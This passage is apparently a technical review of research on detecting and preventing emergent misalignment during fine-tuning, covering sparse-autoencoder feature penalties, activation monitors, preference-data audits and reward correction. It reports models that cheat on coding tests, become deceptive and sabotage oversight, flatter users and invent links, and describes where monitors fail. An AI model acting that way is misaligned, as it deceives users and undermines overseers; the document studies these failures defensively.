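They then varied the number of penalised features from 1 to 20. Misalignment fell as the number grew, with a sharp drop at about 13. The three features that took the set from 10 to 13 did little when penalised alone, so the drop came from constraining enough features together. One explanation is that several features can substitute for one another, and leaving a few unpenalised is enough for the misbehaviour to develop. In that case, steering one feature at a time could miss features that matter only in combination. Larger sets, of up to 100 features, generally reduced misalignment further but also tended to make the model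 learn less from the fine-tuning data.

These experiments are better evidence of cause than steering alone, because they intervene in the training that produces the misalignment. They do not show that misalignment depends only on these 20 features. The researchers built 15 feature sets using different misaligned models and ranking rules, and sets of the same size performed about equally well. This suggests that the chosen features are a workable sample from a larger group, which fits the later finding that misalignment can return with longer training.

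### The need for a model that has already gone wrong

Both procedures start from a misaligned model, so a trainer has to fine-tune once without protection, find the features responsible, and then fine-tune the base model again with the constraint.

The search also takes work. With one answer per prompt, testing 500 features on 44 prompts in two models requires 44,000 answers. Trying 15 strengths on a shortlist of 80 features adds about 106,000, and another language model has to grade them all. This is manageable for a model with eight billion parameters, but larger models require more computation. Ustaomeroglu and Qu have published their feature lists so that other users of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can skip the search. A different model needs its own dictionary and search, and they also ran the search for two smaller models.

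A trainer also has to know what misbehaviour to look for, because measuring the shift and the steering effect requires prompts that bring it out. To see how much of this knowledge they needed, Wang and colleagues ranked features by their change on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of on the 44 prompts. The toxic persona and the three main sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100 (last column of the table), where someone reading through the list might well have noticed them. But two of the ten features fell outside the top 1,000, and the steering test would still have needed some way to recognise a bad answer.

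The researchers describe their case as relatively easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, a language model could grade it reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief enough that the old dictionary still fitted the new model. So far, comparing models has worked much better for explaining a known failure than for finding an unknown one.

### Reusing features in other domains

The resources needed to find the features would matter less if one search could serve many later fine-tuning runs. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used features they had found with financial advice to constrain fine-tuning across six domains. Misalignment fell in all six, by 93% on average at one setting of the penalty. Features found with bad health advice also protected a model trained on bad financial advice. In GPT-4o, the increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned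 ones across the datasets in the main comparison.

This is encouraging for anyone who fine-tunes the same base model repeatedly, but the domains are less varied than they appear. OpenAI's researchers used much the same method to have GPT-4o write wrong advice on every subject, and the BLOCK-EM experiments use datasets derived from theirs. The features could therefore partly reflect a shared style of bad advice, and might transfer less well to the more varied models that Li and colleagues compared.

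Wang and colleagues got a different result when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written material that included faulty mathematics and vulnerable code. Some of the models gave misaligned answers, mostly when they had also become incoherent, but the toxic persona feature was not very active. The researchers think this is a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment, but a trainer who relied on that feature to detect misalignment would still have missed it.

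The toxic persona feature did respond in another unfamiliar case, a GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. This model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 prompts, but the feature was more active in it than in a model trained on honest solutions. In other tests, the cheating model was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. When the researchers repeated the comparison with prompts for those behaviours, they found two further features, one for deception and one for descriptions of crimes. Steering towards them increased the new misbehaviour. Features found from one kind of failure can therefore help to detect another, but they may not include everything that causes it.

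### Watching for the drift during training

Features can also serve as a warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good data, the toxic persona feature was noticeably more active with only 5% bad examples, although the rate of misaligned answers was zero. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. These comparisons are between finished models, so they do not show that the feature gives an early warning within a single training run.

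In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven traits in models during training: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the base model instructions to show it and instructions to do the opposite, and took the difference between the average activations as the trait's direction. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded how far its average activations had moved along each direction, which gave a profile of seven numbers.

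To turn a profile into an alarm, they trained a predictor for each model on four datasets where they had also measured misalignment. The predictor estimates the rate of misaligned answers and raises an alarm when the estimate is above 6%. They tested it on three other datasets with four models of seven to nine billion parameters, which gave 468 checkpoints (saved stages of training), 217 of them dangerous. The trait monitor missed four of the dangerous checkpoints and raised five false alarms. The table compares it with monitors that use other inputs, showing the version of each alternative that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints.

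| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| A single "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven main directions of change, found from the data | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The autoencoder did badly here, but the comparison is little evidence of how well carefully selected features would work. The researchers trained a new autoencoder for each model and gave its features to the predictor without first using steering to test which ones affected misalignment. The type of predictor also accounts for part of the gap. The trait monitor's best result came from a random forest, which averages many decision trees, while the autoencoder did best with a simple linear predictor. When the trait monitor used a linear predictor too, it missed 16.6% of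 dangerous checkpoints, still only about half as many as the autoencoder, and flagged 21.1% of safe ones, slightly more than the autoencoder.

The content of the seven directions mattered. The random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions. The amount of drift alone was not enough to identify dangerous checkpoints. Two Llama runs had moved equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%.

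Nghiem and colleagues also checked that the monitor was not just reacting to fine-tuning of any kind. They trained models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama, harmless training caused 72% as much drift as dangerous training, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

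However, the monitor gave little advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the misbehaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Its main advantage is that reading activations at every checkpoint takes less compute than generating and grading answers. A trainer could run the full behavioural test only on checkpoints that the monitor flags.

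Like the feature searches, the monitor has to learn from models that have gone wrong. When the researchers left bad medical advice out of the four calibration datasets and tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. The low error rates in the main test may therefore be partly due to the similarity between the medical advice in the calibration data and the financial and professional advice in the test data. But the subjects don't always have to match closely. When the researchers calibrated without any of the three harmful-advice datasets but included extreme sports, the monitor missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. Removing extreme sports as well raised this to 68%, largely because the monitor then had almost no dangerous examples to learn from for three of the four models.

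Changes to the model or the training method also make the monitor less reliable. Predictors calibrated on LoRA runs missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when training changed all the weights. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, a random forest calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint, and recalibrating it on the larger model's runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. Recalibration did not solve the problem for models already misaligned when monitoring began.

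## Auditing preference data before training and correcting the reward

The feature searches in GPT-4o and Llama, and the monitor for drift during training, all depended on models that had already gone wrong. Bhalla and colleagues look for problems earlier, in the training data. They work with preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected answer, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the chosen one. The model may learn any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers, including differences the dataset's builders didn't intend. A trainer who knows about an unwanted difference beforehand can correct for it without first training a model to see what goes wrong. The researchers thank their team at Goodfire, an interpretability company, so they have a stake in the approach.

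Most of their experiments use Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a public collection of training data from the Allen Institute for AI. They first fine-tuned the model on Dolci's two million example answers, and the result is the base model here. They then fine-tuned it on Dolci's 260,000 preference pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate model to score answers.

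### Starting from kinds of prompt

Both audits use a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features, which the researchers trained on the base model's activations. Because feature splitting can spread one behaviour over many features, they group related features into clusters and treat each cluster as one concept.

One audit starts from the prompts. The researchers run the autoencoder over every prompt and both of its answers. They record each feature's activity in the prompt and subtract its activity in the rejected answer from its activity in the chosen one. Prompt features that tend to be active together form a cluster representing a kind of prompt, such as requests for taboo fiction. Answer features whose differences rise and fall together form a cluster representing one way chosen answers differ from rejected ones.

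Every preference pair then has a score for how strongly its prompt belongs to a given kind, and a score u for how much more the chosen answer expresses a given concept than the rejected answer does. The researchers take the pairs whose prompts belong most strongly to the kind in question and compute

Δ = (average u over those pairs) − (average u over all other pairs)

A large positive Δ means that chosen answers favour the concept more on prompts of this kind than on other prompts, and a large negative Δ means that they avoid it more.

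Refusals are an example of why the kind of prompt matters. Suppose chosen answers refuse more often than rejected ones across the whole dataset. If u for refusal averages 0.9 on requests for help with a weapon and 0.1 on everything else, Δ is 0.8, and the model will probably learn to refuse dangerous requests. If u instead averages 0.9 on harmless requests for advice and 0.1 on everything else, Δ is still 0.8, but the model will probably learn to refuse people it should help. The average over the whole dataset could be the same in both cases.

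### Starting from features of the answers

The other audit starts from a concept and looks for the parts of the dataset where chosen answers express it unusually often or rarely. The researchers put features that were active on the same texts into 814 clusters and sorted the preference pairs into 512 groups by the subject of their answers.

The researchers group the pairs by the sum of the activity in the two answers. Grouping them by the difference between the chosen and rejected answers would be circular, because every group would then show the difference used to create it. For example, suppose two pairs are about graphic violence, and the refusal is the chosen answer in one and the rejected answer in the other. Their sums are similar, so they land in the same group, and the researchers can then check whether chosen answers in that group tend to refuse.

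The score u measures how a cluster's activity differs between the chosen and rejected answers. Each feature in the cluster gets +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen answer but not in the rejected one, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 otherwise, and u is the average of these values. For example, if six of ten features pass the threshold only in the chosen answer and one passes it only in the rejected answer, u = (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. This scoring stops a few very active features from dominating the result.

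The researchers again compute Δ by subtracting the average u outside a group from the average inside it. Comparing u with zero would mislead, because a feature may be more common in chosen answers both inside and outside the group, for example if those answers are longer.

The 814 clusters and 512 groups form more than 400,000 combinations, and some will show large effects by chance. The researchers split the data in half and keep a combination only if Δ has the same sign in both halves. A meaningless combination would pass this filter about half the time, but they also rank the combinations by the smaller of the two effects, so a large effect in only one half doesn't put a combination at the top. A language model labels the clusters and groups, and a person reads examples to decide whether the model being trained should learn the pattern.

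### How well the audits predicted the outcome

To check the predictions, the researchers trained the model with DPO and compared how it answered Dolci prompts before and after training. For the audit that starts from answers, the predicted changes in the feature clusters accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9), compared with 58% for the audit that starts from prompts. The lower figure is unsurprising because a single kind of prompt often makes up only 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

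These figures are good, but the test was easy. The prompts came from the training dataset, and the prediction and the outcome both relied on the same kind of feature measurement. The result mainly confirms that the model learned to answer such prompts more like the chosen answers. It provides little evidence about the model's behavior on unfamiliar prompts, where emergent misalignment appears.

The particular problems that the audits found in Dolci are more persuasive, because the researchers confirmed them with separate tests. Starting from answers, they found pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request, and the model did worse on standard safety tests after DPO than before. Starting from prompts, they found four narrower oddities:

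- In some physics pairs, the chosen answer flattered the user. One told a person who was frustrated by explanations of photons that the concern was "profoundly valid".
- Chosen answers wrote crude fan fiction that the rejected answers declined to write.
- Chosen answers to questions on sensitive subjects, such as stigma, were full of links, which after training the model usually made up.
- Some pairs taught details of the datasets that researchers use to test AI systems.

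The researchers wrote 100 test prompts for each of these and compared the base model with the DPO model.

| Behaviour | Base model | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the user's physics question (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 |
| Crude fan-fiction content (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.87 |
| Made-up links, total | 37 | 412 |
| Benchmarks correctly named from a description | 8% | 25% |

All four increased, and the made-up links increased elevenfold. Few people would have thought to test for any of them, so finding them is an advantage over comparing a good model with a bad one.

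*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) makes this kind of forecast without internal features, using only the training data to predict whether fine-tuning will cause broad misalignment. It concludes that such forecasts are not yet reliable enough to guide data selection.

The last step of the audit, in which a person reads examples, would also fail on some datasets. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a small model to select 25,000 preference pairs from 740,000 candidates that would pass on either sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, or misalignment. The selected pairs look unrelated to the trait, but training on them strengthened it more than training on a random selection did, both in the small model and in four unrelated models. Feature scores might still identify such pairs.

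### Why subtracting a score removes the incentive

When an audit turns up an unwanted concept, the most direct remedy is to correct the reward. Preference training looks for a policy π, meaning a probability π(y) for each possible answer y to a prompt, that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π0)

Here π0 is the base model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over answers y from the new policy π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart, so β determines how strongly training penalizes departures from the base model.

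The best policy has a simple form, which Bhalla and colleagues take as their starting point:

π*(y) = π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the quantity to be maximised turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

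The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the best choice. Training therefore reweights the base model's answers, multiplying each one's probability by exp(r/β).

Now suppose that part of the reward comes from an unwanted concept, and that a score s measures how strongly an answer expresses it. The score could be the activity of an autoencoder feature or the projection of the activations onto a direction. The trainer replaces the reward by

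r' = r − λs

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The reweighting factor becomes exp(r/β) × exp(−λs/β), and if λs matches what the concept was adding to the reward, the two cancel. Expressing the concept no longer earns anything.

For example, suppose that a base model answers a question correctly half the time and flatters the user in a fifth of its answers, whether they are correct or not. The preference data give one point for a correct answer and, unintentionally, one point for flattery. With β = 1, λ = 1 and s = 1 for flattering answers, the probabilities are:

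| Answer | Base model | Reward | After training | Corrected reward | After corrected training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 40% | 1 | 43.5% | 1 | 58.5% |
| Correct, flattering | 10% | 2 | 29.6% | 1 | 14.6% |
| Wrong, plain | 40% | 0 | 16.0% | 0 | 21.5% |
| Wrong, flattering | 10% | 1 | 10.9% | 0 | 5.4% |

Ordinary training raises correct answers from 50% to 73%, but it also raises flattery from 20% to about 40%. With the corrected reward, correct answers still reach 73% and flattery stays at 20%. The correction holds flattery at the base model's level, much as latent blocking does for a feature. A larger λ reduces flattery below that level, to 8% at λ = 2. A negative λ rewards the concept, which is useful if the trainer wants more of it.

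Cancelling one term leaves the others unchanged because the reward is a sum of separate terms. Bhalla and colleagues get this sum by assuming that the concepts are statistically independent, meaning that whether an answer expresses one concept doesn't help predict whether it expresses another. In practice, a score may also depend on things other than its intended concept. If the flattery score in the example were also 0.5 higher for every correct answer, perhaps because it responded to a confident tone, subtracting it would halve the reward for being correct, and correct answers would reach only 62%. The researchers ran into this problem when they penalised one kind of formatting, such as bold text, and other kinds also became rarer.

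DPO has no separate reward to subtract from, so the correction goes into the loss. By the formula above, a model's probabilities imply a reward of β log(π(y)/π0(y)) for each answer, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. DPO widens the gap m between the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected answers by minimising −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The corrected loss is

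−log σ(m + λ(s_chosen − s_rejected))

At the start of training, m is zero and the pressure to widen the gap is 1 − σ(0) = 0.5. If the chosen answer is more flattering and the added term is 2, the pressure drops to 1 − σ(2) ≈ 0.12, because flattery already accounts for the preference. If the rejected answer is more flattering and the term is −2, the pressure rises to 1 − σ(−2) ≈ 0.88. The model therefore learns mainly from pairs in which flattery cannot explain the choice.

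This correction addresses what an answer expresses, which is not always the problem. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Goodfire, distinguishes a rule against expressing a concept from a rule against relying on it. A recruiter's model that calls a man an engineer because he is a man may write nothing about gender, so a penalty on the content of its answer may miss the error. Preventing this error requires constraining how the model arrives at its answer.

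### Filtering the data and prompting for the trait

Instead of correcting the reward, a trainer can filter the data it comes from, using the same concept score to decide which training examples, or single words, to drop or give less weight. The model then misses whatever else those examples would have taught.

Filtering also works only if the concept is concentrated in a small part of the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that about 75,000 randomly selected examples produced as much sycophancy as Dolci's full preference dataset, so more than 70% of the pairs could be removed at random without reducing it. A filter would do better than random removal only if some examples contributed much more than others, and here the trait seems to come from small contributions across the whole dataset. Fel and colleagues also report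 that changing only the data or only the loss failed to control sycophancy in their experiments.

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes it after training. The reasoning is the same as for preventative steering. If an instruction to flatter the user already brings the base model to the 40% in the worked example, training does not push it further towards flattery. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. With the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in the training prompts, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

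The instruction has to bring out the unwanted behaviour in the base model before training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions that brought it out more strongly also suppressed it better after training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that models with safety training refused to write hate speech even when the instruction asked for it, and inoculation then failed to stop them from learning to write it.

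The trait can also come back when a later prompt resembles the instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the more strongly a prompt revived the behaviour, the closer its activations were to those of the original instruction. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which marks unsafe training text with an invented word, even prompts that negated the instruction often brought the misbehaviour back. A trainer who tests the model only with ordinary prompts would miss this.

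### A test with planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues tested the remedies on five traits they had planted: working the word "goblin" into explanations, gushing cheerfulness, avoiding positions on contested questions, bureaucratic formality, and overconfidence. GPT-4.1-mini wrote a chosen answer with the trait and a neutral rejected answer for about 5% of the prompts in the preference data (13,680 pairs).

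They also had to rewrite about 5% of the example answers from the first stage of training, because several of the traits were almost absent from the model. As the reweighting formula shows, preference training multiplies the probabilities that a model already has, so it has little effect on an answer that the model practically never gives.

The planted traits appeared after training. In the goblin experiment, for instance, half of the answers to a set of benchmark questions mentioned goblins. The researchers then repeated the preference training with one remedy at a time: a corrected reward, inoculation prompting, preventative steering, or deleting the words that scored highest for the trait. The remedies reduced the traits substantially compared with uncorrected training, though by different amounts. Deleting words worked well mainly for the goblin trait, because removing one word removes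 most of it.

The test conditions favoured the remedies. The researchers knew exactly which traits to look for, and their scores separated answers with a trait from neutral ones almost perfectly. GPT-4.1-mini also wrote the planted answers and the examples used to derive the scores, so the two probably matched more closely than they would in natural data. The results are good evidence that the remedies can work when the trainer has an accurate score for a known concept, but an audit of a real dataset may not supply such a score.

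### Restoring refusals in four models

The study of safeguards used a naturally occurring problem, the loss of refusals after ordinary preference training. It covered four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Three were trained on Dolci and the largest on Tulu 3, an older preference dataset, so the problem is not limited to Dolci.

For each model, the researchers defined a refusal direction as the base model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average activation on harmless ones. An answer's refusal score is the highest projection of its token activations onto this direction. They computed all the scores once, using the frozen base model, so that training could not lower a score by changing the activations. They corrected the reward with a negative λ because they wanted more refusals. For filtering, they dropped the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer's refusal score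 most exceeded the chosen answer's.

The table shows each method's results at its best setting, in per cent. "Harmful" is the average share of harmful answers across several safety tests, and "helpful" is the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | Measure | Base model | Ordinary DPO | Filtered data | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful | 15.7 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
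| | Helpful | 88.8 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 84.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Harmful | 12.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| | Helpful | 89.6 | 98.0 | 93.2 | 80.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Harmful | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| | Helpful | 90.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 96.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B | Harmful | 7.4 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| | Helpful | 88.4 | 97.6 | 94.0 | 85.6 |

Ordinary DPO made every model more likely to answer requests, including ones it should have refused. Correcting the reward led to the fewest harmful answers in all four models, and accuracy on general benchmarks stayed within about one point of ordinary DPO. Bhalla and colleagues consider it the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests while keeping refusals of harmless ones low.

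That conclusion seems too favorable given the results on harmless requests. The corrected models answered fewer of these requests than the ordinary DPO models did, and in three of the four cases fewer than the base model did. Filtering reduced harmful answers less, but still brought them down to the base model's level or below while keeping most of the gain in helpfulness. For a trainer who only wants to undo the damage from DPO, filtering looks like the better choice here. Correcting the reward suits a trainer who wants a safer model than the base model, because λ can be set higher than the data alone would justify, whereas filtering can only remove a signal.

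The other two remedies, steering and inoculation prompting, did less well. Steering gave uneven results, and one version weakened the refusal direction. The researchers left inoculation prompting out of the study because they could not get consistent improvements from it. One possible reason, suggested by the difficulty with hate speech, is that a model that already refuses harmful requests may not follow an instruction to comply with them.

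The strength of the correction probably causes some of the needless refusals. For the two smallest models, the best setting was also the strongest that the researchers tried. The harm from a strong correction was clearer when they used the method to make Llama more playful. Average accuracy fell by 0.3 points at the weakest setting and by 10.7 points at a setting 32 times as strong.

The correction also has no term for whether a request is harmful, so it favours refusals on every kind of prompt. In another experiment, the researchers applied a correction for poetic language only to pairs in which the chosen answer was creative writing, which were about 6,400 pairs, or 2.4% of the data. The model's creative writing changed markedly while its other answers hardly changed, and accuracy stayed within one point of ordinary DPO even at high correction strengths. Restricting a refusal correction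 to harmful requests might similarly avoid needless refusals, and the audit that starts from prompts is well suited to finding those requests.

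## Why it is hard to tell which features are spurious

Refusal is right for some requests and wrong for others, so a trainer must decide which prompts a list of features to suppress covers before adding refusal to it. Most features have this problem, because a feature is spurious only relative to a task, and its label doesn't specify the task. Even when the task is clear, the dictionary may split a concept across many features or include it in features with harmless labels.

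### Spurious for which task?

A simple test for whether a feature is spurious is to imagine changing only what it stands for and see whether the right answer changes. Turning a male nurse's biography into a female nurse's doesn't change the profession, so gender is spurious for a profession classifier. But a model that continues biographies needs the feature promoting "husband" and "née" that Marks and colleagues removed from their classifier, because changing the nurse's gender changes the right pronoun in the next sentence. A surgeon's ink mark is spurious even where it improves accuracy, because erasing it from the photograph doesn't make the lesion less malignant. Profession can also be the spurious feature, as it was when Karvonen and colleagues reversed their Gemma test.

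A chat model does many tasks, and a feature that is spurious for one can be necessary for another. If a recruiter fine-tunes one model to sort applicants and to write to them, gender is spurious for the sorting but needed to write "Dear Ms". A medical model should use a patient's sex when considering ovarian cancer, but not when judging whether the patient is exaggerating pain. The same feature may serve both purposes, and one can't tell from its label which purpose it serves in a particular answer. An exclusion list for such a model therefore needs to specify where it applies, for example only to prompts that ask for a hiring decision.

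### One concept in several features

Even if the trainer has decided that gender is spurious for the task, feature splitting makes it hard to find every feature that carries it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting through spelling, because it is easy to check whether a word begins with a given letter. They asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words, trained a probe to recognise each letter from the activations, and looked for autoencoder features that pointed in the same direction as the probe.

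For the letter L, they found two features, one active on words with a lowercase l and the other on words with a capital L. To count such splits, they trained a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). If an extra feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted a split. For L, the second feature added about 0.08 and each later one less than 0.01.

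Splitting became more common when the autoencoder used fewer features per token, and larger dictionaries also make splitting more likely. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "punctuation mark" feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving no feature for punctuation in general. The paper cites an earlier finding that when a dictionary doubled in size, only a third of the features in the larger one represented new concepts.

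When one concept is split across several features, an exclusion list that names only one of them is too short. For example, a trainer who excludes the feature for capital L leaves the feature for small l in place. But the split features have recognisable labels, so someone who reads the labels patiently can usually find them. This gets harder as the number of features grows, and in the BLOCK-EM experiments misalignment fell sharply only after the penalty covered about 13 features.

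### Features with holes

Absorption is harder to notice. In one Gemma dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to stand for "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81. If it never responded to a wrong word, that score means it missed about a third of the S words. One of the words it missed was "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature's component along the "starts with S" direction was about a fifth of the main feature's, but the "short" feature was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much along that direction. Ablating it greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the answer. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S component before ablating the rest, which showed that the "short" feature had absorbed the information about the letter.

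Bussmann and colleagues compared feature dictionaries of different sizes for a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature was active on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own feature.

A small calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation stands for "female" and the second for "the name Lily", so that "she" is (1, 0) and "Lily" is (1, 1). An ideal dictionary has a female feature with direction (1, 0) and a Lily feature with direction (0, 1), so reconstructing "Lily" takes both features, with a total activity of 2. Now suppose instead that the female feature's activity is ReLU(first coordinate − second coordinate) and the Lily feature has direction (1, 1).

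| Word | Ideal dictionary: female, Lily | After absorption: female, Lily | Reconstruction in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "she" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | (1, 0) |
| "Lily" | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | (1, 1) |

The reconstruction is still perfect, but "Lily" now takes 1 unit of activity instead of 2. (If every direction must have length one, it takes 1.41, which is still less than 2.) Autoencoders are penalized for activity, so training favors the second dictionary. Chanin and colleagues prove this for any pair of concepts in which the narrower one never occurs without the broader one. In a test on artificial data, the autoencoder recovered four independent concepts perfectly, but absorption appeared once one of them could occur only together with another. When they let the narrower concept occur on its own 5% of the time, the broad feature stayed active when both concepts occurred, but at two-thirds of its usual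 strength.

The table also shows how absorption weakens an exclusion list. Setting the female feature to zero turns "she" into (0, 0) but leaves "Lily" at (1, 1), with its gender intact. Adding the Lily feature to the list removes both the gender and the name. A person reading the features would have little reason to add it, because a label like "the name Lily" looks harmless. A whole language may have hundreds of such features.

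Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested, mostly for Gemma but also for small Llama and Qwen models. They define its rate as the share of words recognised by the probe on which the letter's own features are all inactive and one other feature clearly takes their place. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and when fewer features were active per token. It probably understates the problem, because it leaves out features that are only weakened and cases where several features share the absorbed information. *HiPACE* (2026) also describes absorption as worse in wider dictionaries, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts. Much of the evidence still comes from spelling, though, which is a poor guide to how often a feature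 for deception or flattery stays inactive when it should be active.

The number of features active per token also affects which kind of error is more common. Chanin and colleagues found that when few were active, letter features rarely responded to wrong words but missed many right ones. When many were active, letter features missed fewer right words but responded to more wrong ones. An exclusion list from a dictionary with few active features therefore leaves much of the concept in place, while a list from one with many active features also removes other things.

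They also tried to make the model give a different first letter by setting the feature for the true letter to zero and activating the feature for another. The model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others, and the edits worked better with a dictionary of 16,000 features than with one of 65,000. A trainer who tested an exclusion on a few convenient words could easily miss the words on which it failed.

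### Concepts that are curved, shared or missing

Unlike the concepts discussed so far, some concepts don't have a single direction. Days of the week form a circle, with Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements in Llama-3.1-8B for concepts including days, ages, temperatures and colours. When they moved the activations gradually from a typical "Wednesday" to a typical "Thursday", the model's answers also changed gradually, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

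A circle lies in a plane, so a dictionary could in principle represent all seven days of the week with a small group of features that together span the plane. The researchers trained five types of autoencoder on this model and found that none learned such a compact representation. Each feature covered part of a curve, and these parts overlapped. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, becoming active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Reconstructing a curve took many more features than the curve had dimensions.

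Suppose a hiring model has learned to prefer younger applicants. Excluding a feature for people in their sixties leaves the features for people in their fifties. It may also push the activations off the curve, to a point that doesn't correspond to any age. The researchers suggest this is one reason steering with single features is often unreliable. Labeling is also a problem, because someone who sees a feature respond to 1987, 1997 and 2007 may dismiss it as a quirk and not notice that it helps the model represent time.

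Other features combine several concepts, so excluding them removes too much. If red triangles are common in the data, an autoencoder can activate fewer features by learning one for "red triangle" instead of separate ones for colour and shape. A trainer who excludes that feature to remove red also loses some triangles. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing an image generator's features for cartoon-style dogs also spoiled its pictures of cartoon-style flowers, because the two shared features.

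A dictionary may also lack the concept altogether. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* describes tests on artificial data with 16,384 known concepts and dictionaries of 4,096 features, on the assumption that a dictionary of that size learns roughly the most common quarter of the concepts. A concept that is rare in general text but common in a fine-tuning dataset could easily be among those it misses. Even a dictionary that reconstructs its data well may miss features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), none of 200 autoencoders trained on artificial data recovered all the true features, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. None merged features in the clean way that the theory of absorption predicts, either, so real dictionaries may go wrong in less orderly ways than the Lily example suggests.

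### How far to trust a label

For a large dictionary, a language model usually writes the labels, which are short descriptions based on texts where each feature is active. A second model then uses the description, without access to the feature's activity, to predict whether the feature will be active on other texts. More accurate predictions give the label a higher score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports an average score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect, for a public Gemma-2-2B dictionary of about 65,000 features. Repeating the test on new random samples hardly changed the average.

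A label score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. The audit checked several other measures on artificial data, where the true features are known, but it couldn't check label scores this way because artificial features have no meaning to describe. Holes, where a feature fails to activate on text that fits its label, also have little effect on the score. If a feature responds to all female words except "Lily", the label "female words" gives a correct prediction on nearly every text that doesn't mention Lily, so the label is accurate but still a poor basis for exclusion. As Chanin and colleagues point out, most interpretation relies on the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Those texts don't show where the feature should have been active but wasn't.

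A score of 0.84 doesn't measure how often labels lead to the wrong choice of features, which is what matters to someone training a model. The SHIFT experiments give a rough indication. Human readers chose features about as well as a ranking by gender labels on Pythia but somewhat worse on Gemma, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to miss features that people had marked as related. Missing a feature is the more serious mistake if the aim is to remove a concept completely.

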